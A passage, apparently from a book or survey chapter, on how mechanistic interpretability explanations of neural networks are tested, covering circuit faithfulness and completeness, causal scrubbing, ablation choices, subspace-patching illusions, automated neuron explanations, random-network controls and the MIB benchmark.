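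GPT-2 small has similar redundancy. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. They also tested a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads and some heads that lower the score of the right name. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, making it more faithful than the 26-head circuit, which was 0.46 away. But the simpler circuit failed the completeness test, because the full model kept much more of its performance than the circuit did when they knocked out random sets of heads or a whole class of heads.

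The 26-head circuit did better, but its result depended on how the researchers chose which subsets to test. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test them all. Wang and colleagues tried ten random subsets and each class of heads, and found only small differences between the circuit and the model. They then built up K one component at a time to make the difference as large as possible, and found sets with a difference of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's whole logit difference. The simpler circuit did about as badly under this search. Completeness requires a small difference for every set, so strictly speaking both circuits fail.

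For minimality, Wang and colleagues found a set K for every head such that removing the head changed the score by at least 1% of the model's logit difference. They considered this enough to show that no head was irrelevant. A reader who required a 10% change would have to drop some heads or reject the circuit.

Wang and colleagues also used their explanation to predict a mistake. If the model finds the right name by discarding the one that occurs twice, repeating both names should cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the first mention of the names and the final clause. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% for the original sentences. When the extra sentence repeated John's name instead, it did so only 0.4% of the time, so the added length was not the cause. The result supports the explanation, although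 they accept that someone could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit.

### Causal scrubbing

A circuit identifies the components that matter, but a full explanation also describes what each one does. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan et al., 2022) introduced a test for such descriptions. If a component only detects whether a number is even, replacing one even number with another should make no difference. An explanation therefore implies that researchers can swap certain activations without changing the network's behaviour, and causal scrubbing makes all of these swaps at once.

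Take an invented network that reads two whole numbers and reports whether their sum is even or odd. The test has five steps:

1. State the hypothesis as a graph and match each node to a part of the network. In this case, part A detects whether the first number is even, part B detects whether the second is even, and part C combines the two results.
2. Choose an input, such as 4 and 7. The correct answer is "odd".
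3. Resample the activations. Replace A's activation with one from another input whose first number is even, such as 12 and 3. Replace B's with one from an input whose second number is odd, such as 5 and 9. Replace the activations of every part outside the graph with those from a random input.
4. Run the rest of the network. If the hypothesis is correct, the answer should still be "odd".
5. Repeat this for many inputs and measure how much of the original performance remains.

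If the researcher had wrongly left B out of the graph, B's activation would have come from a random input. The network would then have been right only about half the time, and the hypothesis would have scored badly.

Researchers often measure performance by loss, a number that is higher when the network's predictions are worse. They compare the loss of the scrubbed network with the loss of the original and with the loss when they pair outputs and inputs at random:

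share of loss recovered = (random loss − scrubbed loss) / (random loss − original loss)

If the random loss is 0.70, the original loss is 0.10 and the scrubbed loss is 0.22, the hypothesis recovers 0.48/0.60, or 80%.

Redwood Research used causal scrubbing to study how a small language model continues repeated patterns and how another model checks whether brackets balance. The method is much harder to use on large networks. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024) that causal scrubbing treats every path from input to output separately. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the full test is often impractical.

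### False hypotheses that pass

In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023), Scheurer and colleagues ran causal scrubbing on artificial graphs whose workings they already knew. The method accepted true hypotheses, and its score reflected how wrong a false hypothesis was, but it failed to reject some false ones.

The main problem was that scrubbing can improve a network's predictions on some inputs and worsen them on others, and these changes can cancel out in the average loss. Suppose the loss is 0.5 on every input before scrubbing, then 0.2 on half of the inputs and 0.8 on the other half afterwards. The average is still 0.5, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss even though the network now behaves differently on every input. Cancellation is more likely when the original network performs poorly, because scrubbing then has more room to improve its predictions.

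One reader of *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* suggested comparing the scrubbed outputs with the network's original outputs instead of with the correct answers. This would reveal the change in the example above. Another participant replied that researchers sometimes want to explain only an average, such as why a model does well on a set of test questions, and that the test should not require more than that.

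Average loss and error on individual inputs are both reasonable measures, for different purposes. A researcher who wants to know what produces a model's good average performance can use average loss. Someone approving an airport weapons scanner needs to know how it treats individual bags, so a test that lets errors on different bags cancel out is unsuitable.

### Statistical tests of six circuits

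A score such as 87% is hard to judge without something to compare it with. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned criteria similar to Wang and colleagues' into statistical tests. Each test starts with a null hypothesis, an assumption that the researchers rejected only if results at least as extreme as theirs would occur less than 5% of the time under that assumption.

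Shi and colleagues defined a circuit by its edges, the connections between components, instead of by the components themselves. They used three strict tests, with these null hypotheses:

- Equivalence: the circuit does better than the full model on between 40% and 60% of inputs. If the two really perform equally well, each should win about half the time.
- Independence: after the researchers knock out the circuit, the remaining network's score on an input is statistically independent of the full model's score. Any relationship would suggest that the circuit left out something relevant.
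- Minimality: removing a given edge changes the circuit's score more than removing an unnecessary edge would, in over 90% of comparisons. To get edges for comparison, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and assumed that those paths did nothing useful.

The minimality test covered each edge separately, with a correction for the number of tests. A circuit failed if even one edge was unnecessary.

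The researchers applied the tests to six circuits. For the two synthetic circuits, a compiler had turned a short program directly into a network, so the correct circuit was known. Researchers had found the other four in trained networks. The induction circuit continues a repeated pattern, the greater-than circuit completes a span of years with a later year, and the docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in a program's documentation. The fourth is Wang and colleagues' name-prediction circuit.

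| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a sequence (synthetic) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Calculating a proportion (synthetic) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail (3%) | Pass | Pass |
| Name prediction | Fail (24%) | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail (7%) | Fail | Fail |
| Docstring | Fail (10%) | Fail | Reports conflict |

The percentages measure how often the circuit did better than the full model. Shi and colleagues list the docstring circuit as passing the minimality test in their main results, but report in their appendix that fewer than half of its edges were significant and that only the induction and synthetic circuits passed.

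The two circuits from GPT-2 small, the largest model in the study, failed all three strict tests. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the name-prediction circuit, and about 50% from the greater-than circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

They also designed two easier tests that compare a circuit with randomly chosen ones. The sufficiency test checks whether the circuit is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits, with the null hypothesis that it is not. The docstring and induction circuits beat random circuits containing 30% of the model's edges, and the two GPT-2 circuits beat random circuits containing 90%. The partial necessity test checks whether knocking out the circuit does more damage than knocking out a random one in more than 90% of cases, again with the null hypothesis that it does not. All four discovered circuits passed when the random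 ones came from the rest of the network, but the docstring circuit failed when they came from the whole network.

These results are compatible. The GPT-2 circuits are much better than random selections of edges, but they do not contain exactly the edges relevant to the task. They could be adequate for a researcher deciding where to look next, but not for one who needs the complete mechanism.

A circuit also passes the easier tests only when the data give strong evidence for it, whereas it passes the strict tests unless the data give strong evidence against it, so it can pass those just because there are too few data. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a bad circuit would pass the equivalence or independence test.

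The equivalence test also does not account for the size of the differences. A circuit fails if it does very slightly worse than the model on every input, but passes if it does far better on half of the inputs and far worse on the other half.

Shi and colleagues also found that, for both GPT-2 circuits, knocking out the entire model appeared to do less harm than knocking out only the circuit. This happened when they replaced activations with those from sentences with different names or dates, but not when they replaced them with zero. They concluded that the damage from a knockout is not enough on its own to judge a circuit.

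### How the settings change the score

Miller and colleagues identified six choices that researchers make when they ablate part of a network:

- how finely to divide the network into parts
- whether to ablate components, the edges between them or whole paths
- what to put in place of the original activation
- whether to ablate at every word or only at particular positions
- whether to remove information from a normal run or restore it to a corrupted one
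- whether to do this to the circuit or to everything outside it.

Miller and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same set of choices. They then retested the name-prediction circuit with different settings. Wang and colleagues had obtained their 87% by ablating heads, although they described the circuit as a set of connections (edges) between heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated the edges outside the circuit, the average score was close to 150%, according to their online summary, also called *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. A score above 100% means that the circuit's output favors the right name more strongly than the full model's does. Some settings gave scores below 0%, which means that the circuit's output favored the wrong name.

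The circuit also scored higher on sentences in which the repeated name came first. Its score rose as the researchers averaged over more sentences to calculate the replacement activations, and about four sentences were enough to reproduce the 87% figure.

Even the order of the arithmetic changed the scores. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all the sentences, then calculated the circuit's average as a percentage of the full model's. Miller and colleagues also tried calculating a percentage for each sentence and averaging the percentages, which gave much higher scores. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 1 and 5, and the circuit's are 2 and 4. Both average 3, so the circuit scores 100% by the first method. By the second, it scores the average of 200% and 80%, which is 140%.

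The averages also hid wide variation between sentences. The score was over 10,000% on some and close to 100% on only a few. As in causal scrubbing, large errors in opposite directions can produce a reasonable average.

Miller and colleagues found similar problems with two other circuits. One identifies which sport a famous player plays, and its accuracy fell to zero when the replacement activations came from a sentence about another player instead of an average. That player always played a different sport, so the replacement pushed the model towards a wrong answer. This result does not refute the original researchers' claim, because they were looking for where the model recalls the fact, not for a complete circuit.

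Some of these choices have a right answer. Miller and colleagues argue that researchers who describe a circuit as a set of edges should test it by ablating edges. Other choices depend on what the circuit is supposed to explain. Replacing activations with zero removes almost everything, including the information that the next word should be a name. Replacing them with their average over similar sentences keeps that information and removes only the identity of the names. A researcher who wants to know how the model recognises that a name should come next therefore needs a different test from one who wants to know how it picks the name.

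Miller and colleagues showed that the correct circuit can depend on the type of ablation, even in a network whose program they knew completely. Their synthetic network calculates what proportion of the letters so far are "x". One of its edges carries only information about each letter's position, which is the same for every input. When they replaced the edge's activation with zero, the network lost this information, so the edge had to be part of the circuit. When they used the activation from another input instead, nothing changed, so the edge was unnecessary.

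A commenter on the online summary argued that every sufficiently clear question has a correct kind of ablation. Miller and colleagues agreed, and said they had meant this when they claimed that the ablation determines the task. But they could not say in general whether it is better to use average activations or activations from a single other sentence. The same commenter suggested that both are substitutes that need less computation than a more thorough test, which would try many replacements and average the outputs. Others might prefer the worst output to the average, since Miller and colleagues recommend reporting worst cases as well as averages.

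Faithfulness is therefore an ambiguous criterion until researchers agree on the settings, and much of their disagreement is about which question to ask. Kuhn's chemists had a similar difficulty with accuracy, because they first had to decide which facts about combustion a theory should match. But circuit researchers can often state their question precisely enough to rule out some settings.

Later work has tried to make the criterion more precise. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) notes that earlier studies defined "faithful" differently, and calls a circuit faithful if researchers can ablate every edge outside it without changing the model's behaviour on the task. It also compares two automatic methods of finding circuits. Both found circuits that shared many components with accepted reference circuits, but one method's circuits were more faithful, so resemblance to a reference circuit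 is a poor substitute for the ablation test.

Researchers still have not agreed on a set of settings for intervention tests. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* recommends testing with several groups of prompts and reporting how the results vary, but says the field has no widely enforced standard. It describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. In 2025 a third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods made the results impossible to compare directly.

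*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) found that GPT-2 small predicted the correct name as the next word 79.7% of the time. Wang and colleagues' figure of 99.3% came from comparing only the two names. A good explanation should also account for the roughly one-fifth of sentences that the model gets wrong on the stricter measure, but a circuit's average logit difference does not show whether the circuit fails on the same sentences as the model.

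### The dispute over subspace patching

The tests so far replace the whole activation of a component or edge, but researchers can also replace only part of it. An activation is a list of numbers, or equivalently a point in space, and a concept may correspond to one direction in that space or to a subspace made up of several. In subspace patching, researchers replace the part of an activation that lies along the chosen direction with the corresponding part from another input. If the output changes as though the concept had changed, they may conclude that the direction represents the concept.

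*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this conclusion can be wrong, because the patch may work by switching on a "dormant parallel pathway", a route that plays no part in the network's normal behaviour.

A simplified example shows how. Consider a network that chooses between a singular and a plural verb. Two numbers in its activations are x and y:

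- x is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but nothing later in the network uses it.
- y is 0 for every normal sentence, but if it were 1, the network would choose a plural verb.

Neither number helps the network choose a verb for a normal sentence. It does that using other activations.

Now a researcher patches along the diagonal direction, which combines x and y equally. A singular sentence has the activation (−1, 0) and a plural one has (1, 0). An activation's position along the diagonal depends on the sum x + y, which is −1 for the singular sentence and 1 for the plural one. The patch moves the singular sentence's activation along the diagonal until the sum is 1, which puts it at (0, 1). Because y is now 1, the network chooses a plural verb. The network never uses the diagonal direction, even though the patch makes that direction appear to represent number.

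Patching x and y separately exposes the problem in this example. Patching x alone changes the activation to (1, 0), which has no effect because nothing uses x. Patching y alone also has no effect, because y is 0 for both sentences. The effect appears only when the patch combines x, which tracks the concept but has no influence, with y, which has influence but does not track the concept.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argued that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion, so a researcher who relied on the definition would reject good explanations along with bad ones. They also argued that the illusions found in practice came from the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their patches. Wu and colleagues agreed that the examples had moved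 the field forward.

This is a case of the Duhem-Quine problem. To test whether the direction represents a concept, the researcher has to assume that the patch changes only that concept, that it leaves the network in a state it might normally reach, and that the method for finding the direction has not picked up a chance pattern in the data. If a patched direction works through a dormant pathway, we can reject the explanation or one of these assumptions. Wu and colleagues' first objection adds another possibility, that the check itself is faulty.

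Makelov and colleagues conclude that a successful subspace patch is not enough evidence on its own, and they look for what else a researcher would need. On this view, the failed check removes the support that the patch seemed to give. The network may still have a direction for the concept, different from the one the researcher found.

Experiments can help with the objection about training and evaluation. If the illusions come from how researchers search for directions, a different procedure should produce fewer of them. The objection about the definition is harder to settle by experiment, because two researchers could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a direction represents a concept. Kuhn and McMullin similarly agreed about how the astronomical systems worked but not about what counted as an explanation.

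### Choices, exclusions and survivors

Every test in this section requires the analyst to make choices. Even the strict statistical tests, which look the most objective, need a performance score, an ablation method, a tolerance and a set of inputs. Shi and colleagues warn that researchers could misuse their tests by trying different settings until a circuit passes. Fixing the settings before seeing the results would prevent this, but it would not show that the settings suit the purpose. A reviewer can ask for a reason for each choice and for the results under reasonable alternatives. If the verdict stays the same, disagreement about the settings does not matter in that case.

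Once researchers have agreed on the ablation method and pass mark, one set of heads with a large enough difference can refute a claim that a circuit is complete. Showing that a circuit is complete is much harder, because completeness applies to every set of heads and nobody can test them all. A circuit that fails the independence test cannot be the whole mechanism under that ablation, but some of its heads may still do what the researchers think they do.

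More than one circuit can meet all of Wang and colleagues' criteria. *An Evaluation of Circuit Evaluation Metrics* describes a network in which component A does the task perfectly. Two other components always output +1 and −1, which cancel out when the network adds all three outputs together. Replacing only one of these two with zero makes the result wrong, and performance falls to zero. Each therefore looks necessary, and both the circuit containing all three components and the circuit containing only A pass the tests for faithfulness, completeness and minimality.

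If the researcher treats the two extra components as one, the larger circuit fails the minimality test, because removing the pair changes nothing. The verdict therefore depends on how the researcher divides the network, even though the network's calculations stay the same. Niels and Iván see this as a strong reason to test groups of components for minimality. That would exclude the larger circuit here, but the number of groups grows as quickly as the number of sets in the completeness test.

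*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) offers a mathematical foundation for explanations that faithfully simplify a network. However, *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* cites another 2025 result suggesting that this approach can become too permissive to be informative, so a reviewer also has to examine the assumptions that connect the explanation to the network.

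## Scores for verbal explanations and checks on networks with a known answer

Many interpretability explanations are single sentences, such as "this neuron responds to legal language". An artificial neuron is one of a network's smallest units, and its activation is a single number. Language models can write hundreds of thousands of these explanations, far more than people could check by hand, so researchers also use language models to score them. An explanation may score well because it is right or because the test is easy. To find out which, researchers can run the same test on a network that has learned nothing, or on one whose mechanism they already know.

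### Predicting activations from a sentence

In 2023 Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small. Their method has three steps:

1. GPT-4 looks at passages of text together with the neuron's activations, and writes a sentence about what the neuron responds to.
2. Given only that sentence and some passages, GPT-4 predicts the neuron's activation at each word.
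3. The researchers calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means that the two are unrelated.

Given the explanation "responds to legal language", GPT-4 should predict high activations at "plaintiff" and "verdict" and low ones at "butter". The explanation scores well if the real activations match this pattern.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, showed that a wrong explanation can also score well. Each score was based on only ten passages, the five that activated the neuron most strongly and five random ones. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The strongest passages all contain "2000", so the mistake will probably show only if a random passage contains "2001". If one passage in 1,000 does, the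 chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the wrong explanation would almost always get a perfect score.

### Separate rates for false alarms and misses

Huang and colleagues designed a stricter test that counts both false alarms, which are words that fit the explanation but do not activate the neuron, and misses, which are words that activate the neuron but do not fit the explanation. They looked for false alarms by having another language model list 20 words or phrases that fitted each explanation and put each one into a sentence. They looked for misses by searching a large body of text for words that activated the neuron and checking whether the explanation covered them.

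Researchers tested 300 explanations, chosen at random from the roughly 1,700 that had scored at least 0.8 with GPT-4. Only 64% of the words that fitted an explanation activated the neuron, and only 50% of the words that activated the neuron fitted the explanation. One neuron's explanation was the names of mathematicians, scientists and artists. The neuron responded to "Einstein" but not to "Stephen Hawking", and it also responded to part of a sentence about an unnamed software engineer.

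Explanations with higher GPT-4 scores did no better on the stricter test. The correlation was −0.1. However, all 300 scores were between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range makes a relationship harder to detect.

The researchers also ran a causal test. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should answer "2024". They replaced a neuron's activation with its value on the prompt "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron represents the year, the answer should change to "2001". They tried similar tasks for other numbers, verbs and places, and found no task in which replacing a single neuron had the predicted effect. They then replaced groups of neurons. On most tasks, the groups picked out by GPT-4's explanations did about as well as random groups. Groups whose activations closely tracked the relevant words did much better.

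The causal test matters to someone who wants to change how the model handles legal questions, but not to someone who only wants to use a neuron to flag legal documents. A failed causal test is also weaker evidence than a successful one, because the neuron may matter for a task that nobody has tested.

Both of Huang and colleagues' tests require someone to decide what a sentence means. One of GPT-4's explanations was "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". If the neuron ignores question marks, one reader could count that as a false alarm, while another could say the explanation never covered them. More than 30% of the explanations contained the phrase "related to", which is equally open to interpretation. Huang and colleagues left ambiguous sentences out of their test, and they suggest writing explanations in a more exact form, such as a programming language. Kuhn's point about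 simplicity also applies to accuracy, since people can agree that an explanation should be accurate but disagree about whether a particular one is.

### Saliency maps and random networks

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

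The salmon was a negative control, a case where a sound method should find nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem, because many of its methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters.

Researchers first noticed this with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly drive the output. If a network labels a photograph "dog", a map that traces the dog's outline looks convincing, but a simple edge-finding program would trace the same outline without using the network.

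Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed replacing a network's trained parameters with random ones and seeing whether its saliency map changes. They illustrate this with the function w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs. A simple map would show w₁ and w₂, which measure how strongly the output depends on each input, so new parameters produce a new map. If a method's map hardly changes, the map cannot be showing what the network learned. They also proposed training a second network on the same images with shuffled labels and comparing the two networks' maps.

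The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed the test with random parameters despite doing well on other measures. Guided backpropagation modifies the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. A retest, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), found that every method that left the gradients unmodified responded to random parameters.

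The result of the check depends on how researchers measure the similarity of two maps. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) compared maps from before and after randomisation using Pearson correlation, which takes account of the values in the maps, and rank correlation, which uses only their order. Pearson correlation was higher, so the same method could fail on one measure and pass on the other if both had the same pass mark.

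Whether a method passes the check also depends on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) made images that each contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape. They trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object for each network, and its maps for a random network looked different, so it passed the check. They concluded that the check gives no reason to prefer ordinary backpropagation to guided backpropagation. If an image contains only one object, a trained network and a random one may both produce maps of that object, because there is nothing else to highlight. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) therefore treats a failed check as a result about one combination of method, network and task.

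### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

A sparse autoencoder is a tool that splits a network's activations into features. It is a small additional network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum:

activation ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction, and each z measures how active that direction is. The list may contain tens of thousands of directions, but nearly every z is 0 for any given word. Researchers call each item on the list a latent and hope each latent corresponds to one concept.

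In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this tool on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the normal models and on copies with random parameters. A language model wrote descriptions of 100 latents from each autoencoder. To score each description, the language model judged whether marked words in passages had activated the latent.

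For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. When the researchers gave the trained model random noise instead of words, the scores fell almost to chance. The scoring method can therefore detect a complete lack of structure, but it could not detect whether the largest model had been trained.

The descriptions of the random network may well have been true. A random network still turns each word into a consistent pattern of activations, so a latent can reliably respond to the word "court", and "responds to the word 'court'" is then a correct description. To look for such latents, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different words, using entropy, which is 0 bits if a latent responds to a single word and 3 bits if it responds equally to eight. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect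 if the latents there represent more abstract concepts. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way, a difference that the standard score did not measure.

The result also depends on the size of the model. Heap and colleagues found a larger gap between trained and random networks for the smallest Pythia models. An earlier study found that automatic scores distinguished trained single-layer language models from random ones well, and another found much more structure in trained chess-playing networks than in random ones.

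Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model unchanged and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. In one version, the directions were random and stayed fixed during training. In another, the directions could change during training but had to stay close to their random starting points. In a third, the patterns that activate each latent were random.

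These partly random autoencoders often scored almost as well as fully trained ones. They scored 0.87 for the accuracy of verbal descriptions, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting a concept such as the topic of a news story, and 0.73 against 0.72 for changing one fact about a city without changing others.

The stricter versions did worse on some measures. Autoencoders with completely fixed directions scored at most 0.62 for changing facts, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for fully trained ones. The version that matched full training on this measure could turn each direction by up to about 37 degrees, which leaves room for some learning. The experiment shows that a high score does not require freely learned directions, though learning may still make a difference. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not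 the tool itself.

### Turning the control into a statistical test

Researchers still have to decide how different the trained and random scores should be. Méloux and colleagues propose running the method on many random networks and calculating:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (1 + number of random networks)

If none of 20 random networks scores as well as the trained one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05. If one does, p is 2/21, or about 0.095. With fewer than 19 random networks, p can't be as low as 0.05, so the trained network would fail however well it scored.

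They applied this to probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a network's activations. They trained probes on BERT, an early language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random copies of BERT. Researchers who compared the probes only with guessing might have concluded that BERT had learned to represent sentiment. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only those on BERT's middle layers beat those on the random copies.

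The other layers may still contain information about parts of speech. Much of that information is already in the numbers that initially represent each word, and it remains after they pass through random layers. The test measures what the trained network adds beyond this.

Researchers can change that question by randomising different parts of the network. In an experiment on place names, Méloux and colleagues kept Pythia's trained word representations and randomised only the later layers. Probes on the word representations alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. This fell to about 38% after the random later layers, whereas probes on the final trained layers did significantly better than probes on the random ones. If the researchers had also randomised the word representations, they could not have separated what the later layers learned from what the word representations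 already contained.

Negative controls are now a common recommendation. The guidelines proposed in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* include running a method on a random network or shuffled labels and checking that the results get worse.

### Finding a planted mechanism

A positive control is a case where a sound method should find something. Researchers can build one by compiling a program into a network, as Shi and colleagues did for their two synthetic circuits, or by training a network to follow a chosen mechanism.

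Korznikov and colleagues built a simpler positive control without a network. They generated 3,200 random directions, added about 20 of them at a time to make artificial activations, and trained four designs of sparse autoencoder on these activations. Each autoencoder had the correct number of latents and was set to use the correct number at a time. When some directions appeared far more often than others, as in real networks, all four designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce activations fairly well with mostly the wrong features.

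*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares methods on a standard set of four tasks: the name-prediction task from Wang and colleagues' study, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, simple multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. It covers four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and one network with a planted circuit.

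The first part of MIB tests methods for finding circuits. It fixes the replacement inputs for each task, so that researchers cannot choose the ones that suit their method, and it keeps some test data private. Its version of faithfulness is:

f = (circuit's score − score with everything ablated) / (full model's score − score with everything ablated)

If the full model scores 4, the circuit scores 3 and the fully ablated model scores 0, then f is 0.75. Mueller and colleagues calculate f for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and combine the results in two ways. The first measure is higher for circuits that perform better, so an f of 1.5 is better than an f of 1. The second measures the distance from 1, so 1.5 is as bad as 0.5. Mueller and colleagues recommend the first to people who want to know what helps the model do a task, and the second to people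 who want to explain everything the model does on that task.

For the planted circuit they can check the answer directly. Each method ranks the network's connections by importance, and its score is the chance that a randomly chosen connection from the circuit ranks above one from outside it. Some of the results are:

| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | Distance from GPT-2 small on name prediction (lower is better) |
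|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Replacing each connection's activation in turn | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Fast estimate, using average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Fast estimate in several steps, varying the input | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Fast estimate in several steps, varying the activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |

The fast methods use gradients to estimate the effect of replacing each connection's activation, so researchers don't have to make the replacements. The version that varies the input in several steps did best overall.

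Replacing each activation in turn gave the best result on GPT-2 small but did worse than a random ranking on the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the method sometimes does badly because it is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and because it measures each connection alone, which may not predict the effect of removing several together. With only one planted circuit, it is hard to know which result better predicts how the method would do on another network.

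The second part of MIB tests methods for finding where a network stores a particular quantity, such as the carried 1 in an addition. The network should carry a 1 when it adds 17 and 25, but not when it adds 30 and 47. If researchers have found where the network stores the carried digit, copying it from the second sum into the first should change the first answer from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of these swaps that give the predicted answer.

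The best method was distributed alignment search, which learns directions from examples of the quantity researchers are looking for. Sparse autoencoder latents did no better than ordinary neurons. For the answer to a multiple-choice question in Llama 3.1, for example, distributed alignment search scored 94% on average across layers, neurons 86% and latents 80%. The comparison favours distributed alignment search because it is trained directly to score well on this test, whereas a sparse autoencoder is trained without information about which quantity researchers will look for.

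No method convincingly found the carried 1. The results for one model were no better than chance, and those for Llama 3.1 were only slightly encouraging. Mueller and colleagues say that the models may not carry a 1 at all, or may store it in a form that these methods cannot detect. The benchmark has no known answer in this case, so a failure could mean that either the method or the hypothesis is wrong, as in the Duhem-Quine problem.

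### What a failed control rules out

If a score does not separate trained networks from random ones, negative controls suggest rejecting it as evidence of what a network has learned. Bayes's theorem supports this rule. If a high score is just as probable for a random network as for a trained one, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the score should not change anyone's opinion about whether the network learned anything.

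The rule gives a definite verdict once people agree on the type of random network, the score and the threshold for p. Anyone who accepts the rule and the BERT results must then stop citing the accuracy of those sentiment probes as evidence that BERT learned about sentiment. The type of random network is the hardest of these to agree on, because it depends on whether the claim is about the whole network or only some of its layers. A verdict on one model may not apply to a larger or smaller one.

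The rule excludes a score or a method, but the individual explanations may still be true. If the explanation "this latent responds to legal language" gets a high score of the kind Heap and colleagues tested, the score is poor evidence that the network learned a legal concept. The latent may still represent one. A researcher could look for better evidence by testing the latent on legal passages that share no distinctive words.

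A score that passes the control may still be high for wrong explanations. Méloux and colleagues call the control a "low bar", because passing it shows only that training affected the score. The mistaken explanation about the years 2000 and 2001 could come from a method that perfectly distinguishes trained networks from random ones. Many rival explanations of a trained network can also score better than explanations of a random one.

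Positive controls can test whether a method finds the right answer only for mechanisms that researchers know how to plant. Mueller and colleagues note that hand-crafted circuits are relatively simple. Korznikov and colleagues used artificial features that occur independently, whereas features in real networks are often correlated. They argue that a more realistic test would only be harder, so a method that fails the easy version is unlikely to pass. This is a reasonable argument for distrusting the three designs that failed, but a method that recovers every planted feature could still fail on a mechanism that a network learned on its own.

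## When several explanations pass the same tests

More than one explanation can pass careful tests. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* describes two studies that examined the same kind of small network and gave contradictory explanations of it.

### Two explanations of group multiplication

The networks had learned group multiplication. A group is roughly a set of operations in which doing any two in a row has the same effect as a single operation from the set. For example, the 120 ways of shuffling five cards form a group. Given two shuffles, the network has to name the one shuffle that has the same effect as doing both.

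Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that the network works with matrices, which are square tables of numbers. Mathematicians can assign a matrix to every shuffle so that multiplying two of the matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them and gives each possible answer a score:

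score(c) = tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹))

Here a and b are the two inputs, c is a possible answer, c⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes c, and ρ gives a shuffle's matrix. The trace, tr, is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. If c is the right answer, undoing it puts every card back where it started, and the trace is as large as possible.

Chughtai and colleagues had several kinds of evidence for their explanation. Scores calculated from two sets of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's outputs. The same two sets accounted for almost everything in the weights that read the inputs and write the outputs. Ablating the parts that the explanation treats as essential destroyed the network's performance, while ablating the rest did not reduce performance and often improved it.

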